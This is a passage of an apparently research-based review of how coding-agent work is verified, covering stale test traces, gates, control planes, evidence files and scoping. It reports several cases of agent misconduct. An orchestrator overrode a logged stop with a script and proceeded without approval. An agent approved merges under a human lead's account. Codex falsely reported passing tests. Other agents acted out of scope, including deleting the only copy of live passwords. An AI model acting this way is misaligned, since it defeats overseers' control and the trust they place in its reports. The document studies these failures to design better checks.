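Coding agents use test output to decide what to change next, so a stale result can lead an agent to try to fix code that already works. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, measured this on short Python functions from the public benchmark HumanEval. For each of 27 functions, they froze one wrong version and one correct version. They then asked a model to revise each version once, with different test reports attached, and allowed it to return the code unchanged.

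In this experiment, a trace is a report of how many tests passed, with details of up to three failures. A current trace came from the code the model was shown. A stale trace came from the wrong version of the function, but the model received it as if it described the correct one. With five runs per function, each figure below is out of 135.

| Sent along with a correct program | Programs Qwen2.5-7B broke | Programs Qwen2.5-14B broke |
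| --- | --- | --- |
| Current trace | 5 | 4 |
| Stale trace | 12 | 34 |
| Neutral text of the same length | 2 | 17 |
| Current pass or fail result only | 0 | 4 |
| No test evidence | 0 | 10 |

For the larger model, the stale trace raised breakage by 22.2 percentage points over the current trace (95% interval 8.9 to 37.0). This difference remained significant after correction for six comparisons (p = 0.034). Neutral text also broke 17 programs, so part of the damage seems to come from giving the model any long text. The 12.6-point gap between the stale trace and neutral text was not significant after the correction, and neither was any comparison for the smaller model.

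One of the functions encrypts text by moving each letter four places along the alphabet. The wrong version moved letters 12 places. Given the correct version and the old failure report, the smaller model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five runs. The inputs and expected outputs in the report were accurate, but the failures came from the earlier, wrong version. The larger model left this function intact but broke others.

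Both models are small and old by late-2026 standards, and Gao and colleagues do not claim that leading models behave the same way. Outdated source code may pose a similar risk. Jarmak describes a test on 17 examples in which models given outdated code snippets wrote plausible code for functions that had since changed.

### Testing a guard against stale evidence

A hash check would have rejected every stale trace in this experiment. Gao and colleagues ran 540 more attempts with the smaller model, half of them with a guard, to test whether such a rule improves the final result. The guard accepted only evidence from the current version, rejected any patch that failed an additional set of tests, and kept the last version that had passed.

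| Outcome | Without the guard | With the guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct programs broken | 13 of 135 | 0 of 135 |
| Wrong programs repaired | 100 of 135 | 93 of 135 |
| Wrong work accepted as complete | 1 of 270 | 0 of 270 |
| Correct work accepted as complete | 219 of 270 | 211 of 270 |

The joint criterion set in advance required the guard to reduce the wrong work accepted without lowering the correct work accepted by more than 5 percentage points. The guard met neither part. There was only one wrong acceptance among 270 attempts, so there was almost nothing to reduce. Acceptance of correct work fell by 3.0 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 8.5 to a rise of 1.1, so a loss of more than 5 points remained possible. The drop from 13 broken programs to none is also weak evidence, because all 13 came from three functions (p = 0.25).

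Tests on larger code were even less conclusive. Four model setups each made 288 attempts at 24 real bugs from nine Python projects, and only 4 to 12 attempts per setup produced accepted work. In three of the setups, more than 95% of attempts ran out of allowed actions. No setup met the joint criterion. The case for binding evidence to a version therefore rests on the logic and on the harm from stale traces, not on a demonstrated gain in finished work.

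### When another revision does harm

A loop can also replace a correct program with an incorrect one even when its test results are current. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues made the smaller model revise each function three times, whether or not the code was already correct. With current traces, 82.0% of programs were correct after one revision, 67.3% after two and 69.3% after three. By the third revision, 85.3% of runs had produced a correct program at some point, so 16% had produced one but ended with an incorrect program.

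Let q be the probability that the program is correct now, a the probability that a revision repairs a wrong program, and b the probability that it breaks a correct one. After one more revision, the program is correct if it was right and stayed right, or was wrong and got repaired:

new q = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a

Subtracting the old q gives the expected change:

change = (1 − q)a − qb = a − q(a + b)

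The change is negative when q is greater than a/(a + b). With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. If q = 0.9, the change is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.06. Among 100 such programs, the revision repairs three of the ten wrong ones and breaks nine of the 90 right ones, which leaves 84 correct.

If a and b stay the same, the share of correct programs approaches a/(a + b), here 75%, with further revisions, whether it starts higher or lower. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same limit for models that revise their own answers to questions.

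The percentages from the forced revisions imply that the second revision broke 26 of 123 correct programs and repaired 4 of 27 wrong ones. The repair rate is therefore a = 0.15 and the breakage rate is b = 0.21, which puts the threshold at 41%, far below the 82% of programs that were already correct. At constant rates, the third revision would have lowered the share of correct programs to about 58%. The share rose slightly instead, so the rates can change within a loop.

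The threshold was much higher when the model could return the code unchanged. With current traces, the smaller model repaired 113 of 135 wrong programs and broke 5 of 135 correct ones, so another revision was worthwhile unless the program was at least 96% likely to be correct. This result is probably too favorable, because the same model had already produced a correct version of each of the 27 functions.

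The formula assumes that the new version always replaces the old one. A harness that keeps the last passing version and requests a revision only after a failed check avoids much of the loss. When a reliable check fails, q is close to zero, so a revision has little correct code to break. This fits the gains Cuadron and Gupta saw when agents received feedback that their work had failed. When Gao and colleagues replayed 900 recorded runs and stopped each one as soon as the model signalled that it was finished, 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. Also requiring the visible tests to pass reduced that to 2.4%.

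### Judgements no machine can check

Some requirements have no test. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, gives the example of a warning that must appear prominently on every relevant form. No formula defines "prominent", but an agent can look at the forms and make a reasonable judgement.

Matsakis, who works on software at Amazon, has the agent write an evidence file with each such judgement. The file lists the inputs the agent used and gives its reasoning in plain language. CI then checks that the file exists and that the inputs are accurate. This check is quick and gives the same answer every time, but it doesn't cover the reasoning. If someone changes one of the inputs, the check fails and an agent has to reconsider the judgement. Other agents can also re-examine old reasoning when nothing has changed, and Matsakis expects them to find mistakes the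 original agent missed.

His tool, Habeas Codicem, requires the evidence file to list some of the inputs. If a developer has labelled a function as part of a requirement, or tied a test to it, the file must include that function or test. Where the agent chooses the inputs, it can leave one out. For example, if it lists the form but not the style sheet that sets the colours, someone could later turn the warning pale grey and the check would still pass.

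An evidence file can show that an agent considered a requirement and which versions of the listed inputs it used, but the agent's conclusion may still be wrong. Matsakis describes a technique he is trying out and gives no error rates. The reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment were right about finished code only 53% of the time, which is a reason to have a person read the evidence file for each important requirement.

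### A bad test on the right code

A test's oracle can be wrong even when the record of its result is in order. Suppose the shop's refund test compares each refund with the list price instead of the price the customer paid. The test passed on the exact version being shipped, nothing has changed since, the test runner is a suitable source and no other result contradicts it. A customer who paid £60 for a £100 coat can still get £100 back.

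No hash or receipt can detect that a check wrongly passed the work. *Bounded Loops* says that its own receipts establish that a gate passed the work, but not that the work deserved to pass. It adds that if the same model wrote both the code and the checker, the two may share a mistake even when the system keeps them strictly apart. In one of the four setups that Gao and colleagues tried on real bugs, the guarded agent completed six wrong repairs because the tests the gate relied on had passed incorrect code.

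## How are stages and gates enforced, and do they improve the outcome?

Rules about evidence only matter if something stops the work when the evidence is missing. Teams enforce gates by instructing the agent to respect them, fixing the specification and plan before the agent starts, or running the gates in code that the agent cannot change. Agents sometimes ignore written instructions, but they can't skip a gate in code unless they can access that code. It is less clear whether enforced gates lead to better software. In one experiment, turning a reviewer's advice into a gate reduced the number of wrong results that got through from 14 to 2 in 1,800 cases. In another, agents under a very strict system solved about half as many tasks as an ordinary agent.

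### One change through a gated workflow

Suppose an online shop wants to let staff refund part of an order, but total refunds for the order must never exceed what the customer paid. The table shows what a fully gated workflow might require at each stage. It combines rules from several systems described below with ordinary release practice.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence required | Who produces it | Who checks it | What makes it void |
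| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | The text describes the refunds the shop needs | Approved text with acceptance criteria, stored with its hash | The agent or a product manager | The person responsible for refunds | Any edit after approval |
| Plan | The steps cover every criterion | A list that links each criterion to files and tests | The agent | A script for gaps, a person for sense | A change to the specification or the plan |
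| Code | The agent changed only what the plan lists | The diff and the list of changed files | The version control system | A script that compares the list with the plan | Any later edit |
| Test | The code meets the criteria | Results from tests the agent cannot edit, with the hash of the code | CI | The gate | A new commit, or a change to the tests or environment |
| Review | Someone other than the author found no blocking fault | A written verdict on this exact diff | A person or a second agent | The gate, which confirms who the reviewer is | A new commit |
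| Merge | The code being merged is the code that passed | A gate receipt with the hashes, results and approvals | The gate | The repository, which refuses a merge without one | Another merge in the meantime |
| Release | The package comes from the merged code | A signed build record | The build system | The deployment system | A package whose hash differs from the record |
| Operation | Refunds work for real customers | Refund totals compared with payments | The monitoring system | The engineer on duty | A newer release, or a gap in the measurements |

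Say the agent's first version compares each refund with the payment but ignores earlier refunds, so a customer who paid £60 could get £40 back twice. A test based on the acceptance criteria fails, and the agent corrects the sum. The tests now pass, but the reviewer notices that two staff members could issue refunds at the same moment, before either shows up in the total. The agent changes the code so that the second refund waits for the first. That change makes the earlier test results stale, so CI has to run again before the reviewer judges the new diff.

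Some systems use a deterministic control plane, ordinary code that decides whether work may move to the next stage. It gives the same answer for the same records, and no language model takes part. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) describes one that runs on top of existing agents such as Claude Code and Cursor. It starts a phase only after the end of the previous one has been recorded. It ends a phase only after every required agent has left a receipt and, if agents wrote files, a security scan of the new lines has found no problems. After three failed automatic repair attempts, it hands the work to a person. When a person rejects work at a human gate, it logs the rejection, reopens the phase and resets the count of attempts.

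One part of this system still depends on the agent's cooperation. The agent has to run a command to record which files implement an acceptance criterion. If it edits a file without running the command, the control plane flags the file later but can't prevent the edit. Madatha planted violations to confirm that the checks fire, but did not measure whether the checks improve the software or how much time they take.

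### Instructions, structure or code

*Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) distinguishes the three ways of enforcing a gate by what the agent can ignore. The table applies them to the rule that code must pass its tests.

| Mode | How a team applies the rule | Example | What the agent can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion | The prompt tells the agent to write the test first and make it pass | superpowers, a set of instructions for coding agents | Skip the test, or weaken it until it passes |
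| Structure fixed in advance | People settle the specification and task list, then trust the agent to build | Spec Kit, GitHub's toolkit for specifications | Depart from the plan once it starts writing code |
| Controls the agent cannot edit | The system locks the tests, and a test runner records the result | Consort, Hartman's own framework | Write wrong code that the tests don't catch |

In Consort, a program chooses the next step, and people approve the work at each gate. A pass counts only if the test runner reports it after running the code against a disposable copy of a real database. Frameworks don't always stay within one mode. For example, BMAD, another framework in Hartman's comparison, added gates enforced in code while Hartman was still revising the paper.

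Written instructions often work. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) turned instructions from projects' context files (standing guidance that an agent reads at the start of a session) into scripts that check compliance, then ran them on 6,541 agent-written commits from 268 repositories. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and ones they essentially never followed. Because an average compliance rate would hide this split, a team needs to know which specific rules its agent ignores so that it can enforce those in code.

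In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a 278-word rules file and a gate on agents working on small web applications with their permission prompts turned off. The gate was a filter between the agent and a mock service that blocked forbidden requests, such as calls to a route marked "do not use". Agents attempted a forbidden action in 5 of 90 steps behind the gate, three times without the rules file and twice with it, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. When Dhuri removed the gate and gave the agents a neutral file of the same length, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service itself refused three of them. Because of an error in the run script, the experiment never tested these requests with the rules file and no gate, so it can't show how many violations the file alone would have prevented.

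The rules file also did some harm. Its rule to add idempotency keys (identifiers that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice) conflicted on these tasks with its rule to do exactly what the task asks. Three of the four agents followed the task. Codex followed the rule about keys and scored 67.7% on hidden tests, compared with 99.0% without the file. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported the task complete with all tests passing while more than half of the hidden tests failed. Those 11 steps came from only four repositories, and the hidden tests reflect Dhuri's own view of which rule should take priority, but the result still shows that adding an instruction can lower an agent's score.

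*Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct comparison of instructions and code. In the study, agents translated a particle-physics program from Fortran to C++ in a loop where one agent wrote and another reviewed. One version of the loop enforced its limits in code, and no agent exceeded them. The other version stated the limits in the prompt, and its agents often exceeded them, in one case reaching 67 rounds against a limit of 30.

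Both loops used Claude Opus 5. The enforced loop finished 12 to 15 files in each of three runs, and the prompted loop finished 13 and 15 files in two runs. Enforcement limited the agents' effort but did not noticeably change how many files they finished. The two loops also used different harnesses, so the limits may not explain every difference between them.

Both versions used a script that stopped agents from getting too far ahead of the people checking their work. The script would not open a new group of files while three finished groups awaited approval, or while a waiting group contained a file that had failed its checks.

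### An agent that polices itself

*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) studies a workflow that relies almost entirely on instructions to make agents follow its rules. A main agent, the orchestrator, gives each task to an executor agent, with a list of files the executor may change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the project folder with an inventory taken at the start of the round. If it finds a change that no task declared, its instructions are to record the change and stop.

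The study covers nine features in seven projects, all of which Abdo and Brom ran themselves. Five of the nine produced books, a research dossier or a research paper instead of software. The orchestrator logged 247 checks and flagged undeclared changes in 11, but the check stopped the work in only four of those.

| Source of the undeclared change | Checks flagged | Work stopped by the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
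| Cloud-sync software | 6 | 3 |
| The orchestrator, on request or with permission | 3 | 0 |
| A command that verified a task | 1 | 0 |
| An executor | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 4 |

Many of these changes were harmless, such as temporary files left by the sync software, so continuing was often sensible, but the rules did not let the orchestrator make that decision. The 11 flagged checks are a minimum, because Abdo and Brom found more undeclared changes in checks that the orchestrator had recorded as clean.

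The most worrying case came from a book project. The orchestrator asked whether to replace a chapter's figures, took an ambiguous reply as consent, and added four tasks to the approved list. A reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks. Within two minutes, the orchestrator edited them and sent them out without asking the authors or requesting another review. When the authors later ordered it to restore the figures, the check flagged the restoration, and the orchestrator logged a stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to change that entry to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the stop remained in the log, but the orchestrator carried on.

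The executors did better, leaving only one undeclared change in the project folders. Abdo and Brom never ran the workflow without the file lists, so it's unclear whether the lists restrained the executors. They also had Claude Code analyse the logs it had written itself. They suggest moving the check and the stop into software that the model can't override, but have not tested this.

A gate in code also fails if the agent can act as the person who approves the work. Abdo and Brom cite a twelve-week study of a financial technology startup that had begun to require review by someone other than the author. Of the 263 merges made after the requirement began, 71 were approved only by an agent using the technical lead's account.

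### A reviewer with and without a gate

*Proof-or-Stop* (Huang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of letting a review block the work. Like Koch's design, its system moves to the next stage only when current evidence about the exact code supports the agent's claims. Otherwise the agent must repair the work, report that it falls short, or stop.

The experiment consisted of 9,240 runs. For each setup, the main comparisons used 1,800 cases in which the team had injected a fault. The team counted how often the agent delivered code that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones.

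| Setup | Wrong code that passed the visible tests | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple loop with a compute budget | 31 of 1,800 | 1.7% |
| Loop with a reviewer whose verdict is only advice | 14 of 1,800 | 0.8% |
| Loop with a review that the work must pass | 2 of 1,800 | 0.1% |

In the preregistered comparison, the full gate did better than the simple loop by 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 2.5). The simple loop already avoided the error in more than 98% of cases, so this is a large relative reduction in an uncommon error.

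An agent with a reviewer gets more computation and a second look at its code, and either could help even if the review can't block anything. The advisory setup helps separate these effects from the gate's, because the agent had a reviewer but could continue whatever the verdict. According to Proof-or-Stop's own project page, wrong results fell from 14 to 2 when the review became a gate, with nearly the same number of tokens used. More computation is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The absolute drop was larger between the simple loop and the advisory reviewer, with 17 fewer wrong results compared with 12 for the gate.

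If the cases were independent, a split as uneven as 14 to 2 would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time. But the experiment used only 24 tasks and one family of models, and many of the cases are repeats of the same task, so the real uncertainty is greater. The team was also testing its own system, whose code was not yet public in August 2026.

*ResearchLoop* (2026), a smaller study of AI-assisted research, similarly reports that removing a gate on evidence raised the rate of unsupported claims by 5.41 percentage points across 16 tasks. The tasks involved drawing conclusions about software, such as comparing benchmarks, not delivering code.

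Counting only the wrong work that gets through can make an overly strict gate look good, because a gate that rejected everything would let no wrong work through.

### When nothing gets through

*LoopSkill* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that came close to this. Only one program, the State Gateway, can update the official record of the work. It accepts an agent's report only if the identifiers of the task, the code, the report and the agent's role all match. A separate agent then reviews the work. Before the final acknowledgement, the Gateway also requires confirmation that the timer that keeps restarting the loop has paused.

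The team tried three setups on 20 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, and gave each setup 30 minutes per task. A separate process then froze the code and ran hidden tests on it, whether or not the workflow had finished. Two of the 60 runs could not be scored.

| Setup | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary coding agent | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Coding agent and a reviewer | 11 of 19 (58%) |
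| LoopSkill | 7 of 19 (37%) |

The ordinary agent solved every task that LoopSkill solved, plus six more. If a task solved by only one of them were equally likely to be solved by either, a 6–0 split in either direction would have a probability of 2 × 0.5^6, or about 3%. The agent with a reviewer also solved every task that LoopSkill solved, plus four more, and the same calculation gives a 4–0 split a probability of 12.5%.

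None of the 19 scored LoopSkill runs reached the final acknowledgement, so as a gate on finished work, the system passed none of the 12 wrong patches and none of the seven correct ones.

Most of the blocked runs failed because of procedural problems, not because a check found a fault in the code. In eight, the report did not match the recorded code or had the wrong format. Six failed while the system was starting up or identifying the agents, three stalled over whether a message had arrived, and two broke a startup or access rule. The model had to choose the right hash from several, copy long identifiers between systems and fill in strict forms. Zhao and colleagues propose that software fill in these details while the model deals with the code. The single test command in *Nidus* follows the same idea.

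The result is exploratory. Zhao and colleagues had planned 140 runs but cut the study to 60 after seeing some of the results. They tested one version of LoopSkill with one model setup, and the 30-minute limit may disadvantage a system designed for longer projects. But their own system did poorly, so the result is hard to attribute to favouritism.

### Refusing bad work and finishing good work

In engineering, "safety" means that a system never does certain bad things, and "liveness" means that it eventually does the useful thing. A gate that never opens provides safety without liveness, and one that always opens does the reverse.

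The more gates there are, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse correct work. If each of eight gates wrongly refuses 5% of correct work, independently of the others, a correct change has about a 66% chance (0.95^8) of passing all eight at the first attempt. If the agent can retry once at each gate, and the second result is independent of the first, the chance of passing all eight rises to about 98%.

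Retries can also help incorrect code pass. If a gate's verdict varies at random and it passes a wrong patch 25% of the time, two attempts give that patch a 44% chance of passing. Repeating the check makes no difference if the gate always gives the same verdict on the same code. The safest retry therefore corrects a missing record or a misdirected report without judging the code again.

A system's refusal to proceed can be worth the delay. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a production system that stopped instead of reusing an approval and a CI result that had both become stale, though this is only one incident.

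A gate can also let broken code through and then block the urgent fix, as happened in a case Meiklejohn (2026) describes in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*. The gate required every pull request to have a permit, backed by a file that pointed to passing tests. The agents supplied the permits, files and passing tests, but none of the tests checked whether the web page loaded without crashing. The recorded waivers in Koch's design would deal with the problem of the blocked fix.

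Wrong refusals are usually easier to notice than wrong approvals. *Bounded Loops* describes two ways a gate can decay as the code around it changes. It may become stale and reject good work, which leads someone to complain, or it may become hollow, so that it still runs but no longer checks anything useful, and nobody notices. The paper predicts that hollow gates will be the more common problem and proposes testing this by replaying a fixed set of work through each gate as the repository changes and recording how much of the bad work the gate still catches. A team could do the same with a few deliberately broken patches.

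*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) forbids an unattended agent to declare success unless the relevant gate has run and passed. This prevents the agent from inventing a result, but if the gate checks too little, the agent can follow the rule and still deliver broken software.

### Why no design has won

The results for Proof-or-Stop, Abdo and Brom's workflow, and LoopSkill can't be ranked because each study measured something different. Huang and colleagues counted wrong code that got through. Abdo and Brom recorded whether an agent obeyed a rule to stop, with no comparison group. Zhao and colleagues counted solved tasks and finished workflows. None compared ways of enforcing the same gate while measuring both bad work accepted and good work refused.

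Each team also tested a system it had built. The builders knew how to operate it and chose the tasks and settings, so a team that adopts it may not get the same results. LoopSkill's failures could equally come from an awkward interface that a later version could fix, so they don't show that strict gates are a bad idea in general.

Hartman has proposed an experiment that would address part of this. The same agent would build the same features under several frameworks, and independent judges would score the results without knowing which framework produced them. They would count defects that a framework's own gates missed, tests that an agent deleted or weakened, and tokens spent per shipped feature. Hartman had not run the experiment when the paper appeared, and presents Consort's expected advantage as a hypothesis. The plan has no count of correct features that a framework refuses or never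 finishes, so it could not detect a failure like LoopSkill's.

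## What can be checked before any code is written?

Before an agent writes any code, people and programs can check whether the requirements are clear enough to test, whether the plan covers them, and whether the plan's assumptions about the existing code are true. Fixing a mistake at this point may mean rewriting a paragraph instead of making several connected code changes. The best evidence that such checks help comes from a system that made agents inspect the relevant code before editing it. This increased the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks they solved by 5 to 12 percentage points. The checks are much less effective at catching errors in a specification that is clear and consistent but wrong.

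### From a vague request to three criteria

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to "let customers cancel orders". Nobody can test whether the result is right, because the request doesn't settle what happens once a parcel has left the warehouse. The owner could replace it with three acceptance criteria:

1. If a customer cancels an order that has not shipped, its status becomes "cancelled" and the shop refunds the full payment.
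2. If the order has shipped, the shop refuses the cancellation and leaves the order unchanged.
3. Cancelling an order returns its items to stock once, even if the customer presses the button twice.

A reviewer can search the specification for gaps and contradictions and compare it with the existing code. The second criterion, for instance, is workable only if the shop records when an order ships. The reviewer can also check that the plan, which lists the files the agent intends to change, assigns some work to every criterion. Each criterion can become a test before the feature exists. That test should normally fail on the current code. If it passes, it probably doesn't test the new feature.

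Traceability means recording which file and which test belong to each criterion. Here is a first attempt for the cancellation feature:

| Criterion | File in the plan | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Cancel and refund before shipping | `orders/cancel.py` | `test_cancel_before_shipping` |
| 2. Refuse after shipping | `orders/cancel.py` | `test_refuse_after_shipping` |
| 3. Restock once | `stock/restock.py` | None |
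| None | `emails/newsletter.py` | None |

The third criterion has no test, so a double click could add the items to stock twice without anyone noticing. The newsletter file has no criterion, so either the agent plans to do something nobody asked for or the owner forgot to write down a requirement. A criterion with no file would be missing from the plan. A script can find all of these gaps before coding starts.

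Links are also useful after the coding stage. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, treat a task that names a file that never appeared as evidence that nobody implemented the specification.

A complete table shows only that someone linked each criterion to a test, and that test may be a poor one. *FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark of features that change over several stages. Even when agents wrote tests aimed at every criterion, their code had an average pass rate of only 50.4% on the benchmark's hidden tests for the new behaviour.

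### Spec-driven development

In spec-driven development, the agent works from a specification instead of a series of chat messages. Piskala's guide *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) distinguishes three levels. Spec-first teams use the specification to guide the initial work, while spec-anchored teams also keep it up to date as the code changes. In spec-as-source development, people edit only the specification and regenerate the code from it.

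GitHub's Spec Kit creates a folder for each change containing a specification, a plan and a task list. The user starts each step. Kiro, Amazon's coding environment, keeps separate requirements, design and task files for each feature and prompts the user for approval between phases. It can also derive tests from the requirements.

Agarwal and colleagues studied how people use such tools by interviewing 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built one, and analysing Reddit discussions. They also examined 266 active public repositories with 36,890 specification files, most of them written with a tool called OpenSpec.

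Most of the tool users read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. Nearly all participants verified the code mainly with tests that agents had written. In the repositories, 98.3% of specification files had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the inline comments on them. People may have discussed the files elsewhere, but the public record shows little human review.

Specifications also go out of date, especially when they include implementation detail such as the names of functions and files, which can change while the intended behaviour stays the same. The guidance in Spec Kit and OpenSpec is to leave this detail out, but an estimated 77.6% of specifications contain it. That estimate comes from a language model's judgements of a sample of 1,000. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish two causes of a mismatch between specification and code. If the specification sets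 a 30-minute session limit and the agent builds a 60-minute one, the agent has drifted from the specification. If the team later decides on 60 minutes and changes only the code, the specification has decayed. An automated comparison finds the same mismatch in both cases and can't determine whether to correct the specification or the code.

Most practitioners thought specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate the effect of specifications from the improvement in models over the same period. One team on Reddit reported that spec-driven runs used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long as direct prompting, and the team "couldn't prove it improved the code". The interviewees were volunteers and probably keener on the method than most developers, so the lack of a clearly demonstrated gain is notable.

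### Checking a specification against the existing code

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes an unusually thorough attempt to find mistakes before coding. The software was Abenhaïm's own coding agent, which had 717,725 lines of code. Closing the agent's panel stopped any response in progress. The planned change would let the response continue and reappear when the user reopened the panel. No existing test covered the new behaviour.

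The agent wrote a specification and then compared it with the source code in 14 separate sessions. It made about 85 corrections, and the number of affected files rose from 110 to 160 as it found dependencies it had missed. It found nothing to correct in the fourteenth session, so Abenhaïm froze the specification. The agent then wrote the code and compared it with the frozen specification in 17 more sessions, which led to 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped after two sessions in a row with no corrections.

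The total was 201 corrections before a person ran the program, though only about the first 85 came before any code was written. Abenhaïm saw no bugs on the first manual run or in about 30 later sessions of use. The work took three days and cost $2,430 in model fees.

The count of 85 specification corrections includes about 25 that are estimated, because the records for five sessions were lost. Nobody independent confirmed that the 201 findings were real defects, and Abenhaïm's company makes the agent. There was also no comparison to show how the change would have gone with fewer sessions or none.

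The number of corrections did not fall steadily. The fifth check of the code led to two, the eighth to 13 and the fifteenth to ten, before the two sessions that led to none. One session without corrections is therefore weak evidence that the work is finished. Two are better evidence, but the same model ran every session, so a fault it could not recognise would be missed each time.

### Plans that a developer can contest

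Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the code and proposes changes before making any. For *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners about such plans, and five admitted accepting plans they did not fully understand. One reason is that a polished plan can rest on guesses the reader can't see.

The Waypoint system makes the agent list its assumptions and the evidence for each. An assumption may rest on a named file, an outside source or a test still to come, or the agent may assert it without evidence. The plan also lists the alternatives the agent rejected, and each phase ends with criteria that have a yes or no answer. Criteria with no reliable automatic test, such as whether a layout looks right, are labeled for a person to judge. The developer can reject an assumption, comment on any passage, edit the text or add a criterion. The agent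 may start coding only after the developer accepts the plan.

Felder and colleagues tested this with 16 developers and two features for an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew. Each developer planned one feature in Waypoint and the other in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, and the order varied. Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without further help. The study defined a commitment as a request the developer made during review that ended up in the accepted plan.

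| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to review and revise | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Comments and requests from developers | 54 | 83 |
| Those asking for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Those about required behaviour | 7 | 15 |
| Commitments the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average time to implement | 15.0 minutes | 21.7 minutes |
| Average cost to implement | $3.29 | $4.15 |

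The developers raised more points that matter for verification, and agents carried out nearly all of them. But Waypoint also instructs the agent to run each check and attach the result while it codes. This instruction may explain much of the difference in how many commitments were carried out, because six of the seven missed in ordinary plan mode concerned planned tests, final verification or step-by-step delivery. The commitments also differed between the two groups.

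Developers were more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan (3.88 versus 3.38 on a five-point scale), but they did no better on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan. A format that raises confidence more than understanding could lead people to approve bad plans. However, such a short quiz could easily have missed a modest improvement.

All 32 implementations passed every test of the requested features, as did 16 more runs without a plan. The tests missed a serious failure in which one agent, working from an ordinary plan, wrote the server code but never made the planned web and mobile changes. Comparing the result with the plan exposed the missing work.

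### Stating what the agent may touch

A specification can also set limits on the work. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents go beyond a harmless request. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains obvious rubbish and `.env.old`, a file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. An agent that deletes everything completes the task but also destroys the passwords.

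In a pilot, the team ran 76 such scenarios twice, with prompts that differed only in a block stating what the user had authorised. The figures are the shares of runs in which Claude Code did something out of scope.

| Model | With the block | Without the block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

For GLM-4.6, the 17.1% is 13 scenarios, and the agent stayed within scope in all 13 when the block was there. Chance alone is unlikely to produce that (p = 0.0002), but the size of the effect is less certain. The team picked the pilot scenarios by hand, and the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points in a larger set that also varied the wording, files and distractions. Repeating the MiniMax runs without the block under a different random seed gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

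The harness also affected how often agents acted out of scope. Across 500 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which prompts the user before continuing. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up designed to provoke this behaviour, found it in 19.51% of runs across 20 combinations of harness and model.

Stating the scope takes little effort and seems worthwhile, but Qu and colleagues suspect that agents match their actions to the wording of the scope statement instead of working out the boundary themselves. If so, an agent may still overstep wherever the statement omits a limit. A written scope also makes possible file checks like those in Abdo and Brom's workflow.

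### Making the agent look before it edits

An agent can have a good specification and still start editing before it has read the code that matters. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, built a system called ECLoop to prevent this. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads the bug report and the structure of the repository, and lists what the agent should find out before it edits or submits. One condition might be to inspect every function that calls the one it wants to change.
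2. Ordinary code works out which functions and files each condition refers to, and drops any condition it can't check.
3. As the agent works, ECLoop reads the log of its commands and marks conditions as met. The agent's own statement that it has looked at something does not count.
4. If the agent tries to edit or submit too early, ECLoop holds the action and lists what is missing. After three holds on the same action, it lets the action through and records the unmet conditions.

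The team ran all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with two models and two harnesses:

| Harness and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% |
| Codex, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% |

All four gains are statistically significant. In the first row, ECLoop solved 68 tasks that the plain agent had failed, but failed nine that the plain agent had solved. Token use fell by between 1.4% and 12.1%, probably because agents spent less time on fixes that did not work. By contrast, having the model review and revise its own finished patch lowered the success rate by 1.4 to 1.8 points.

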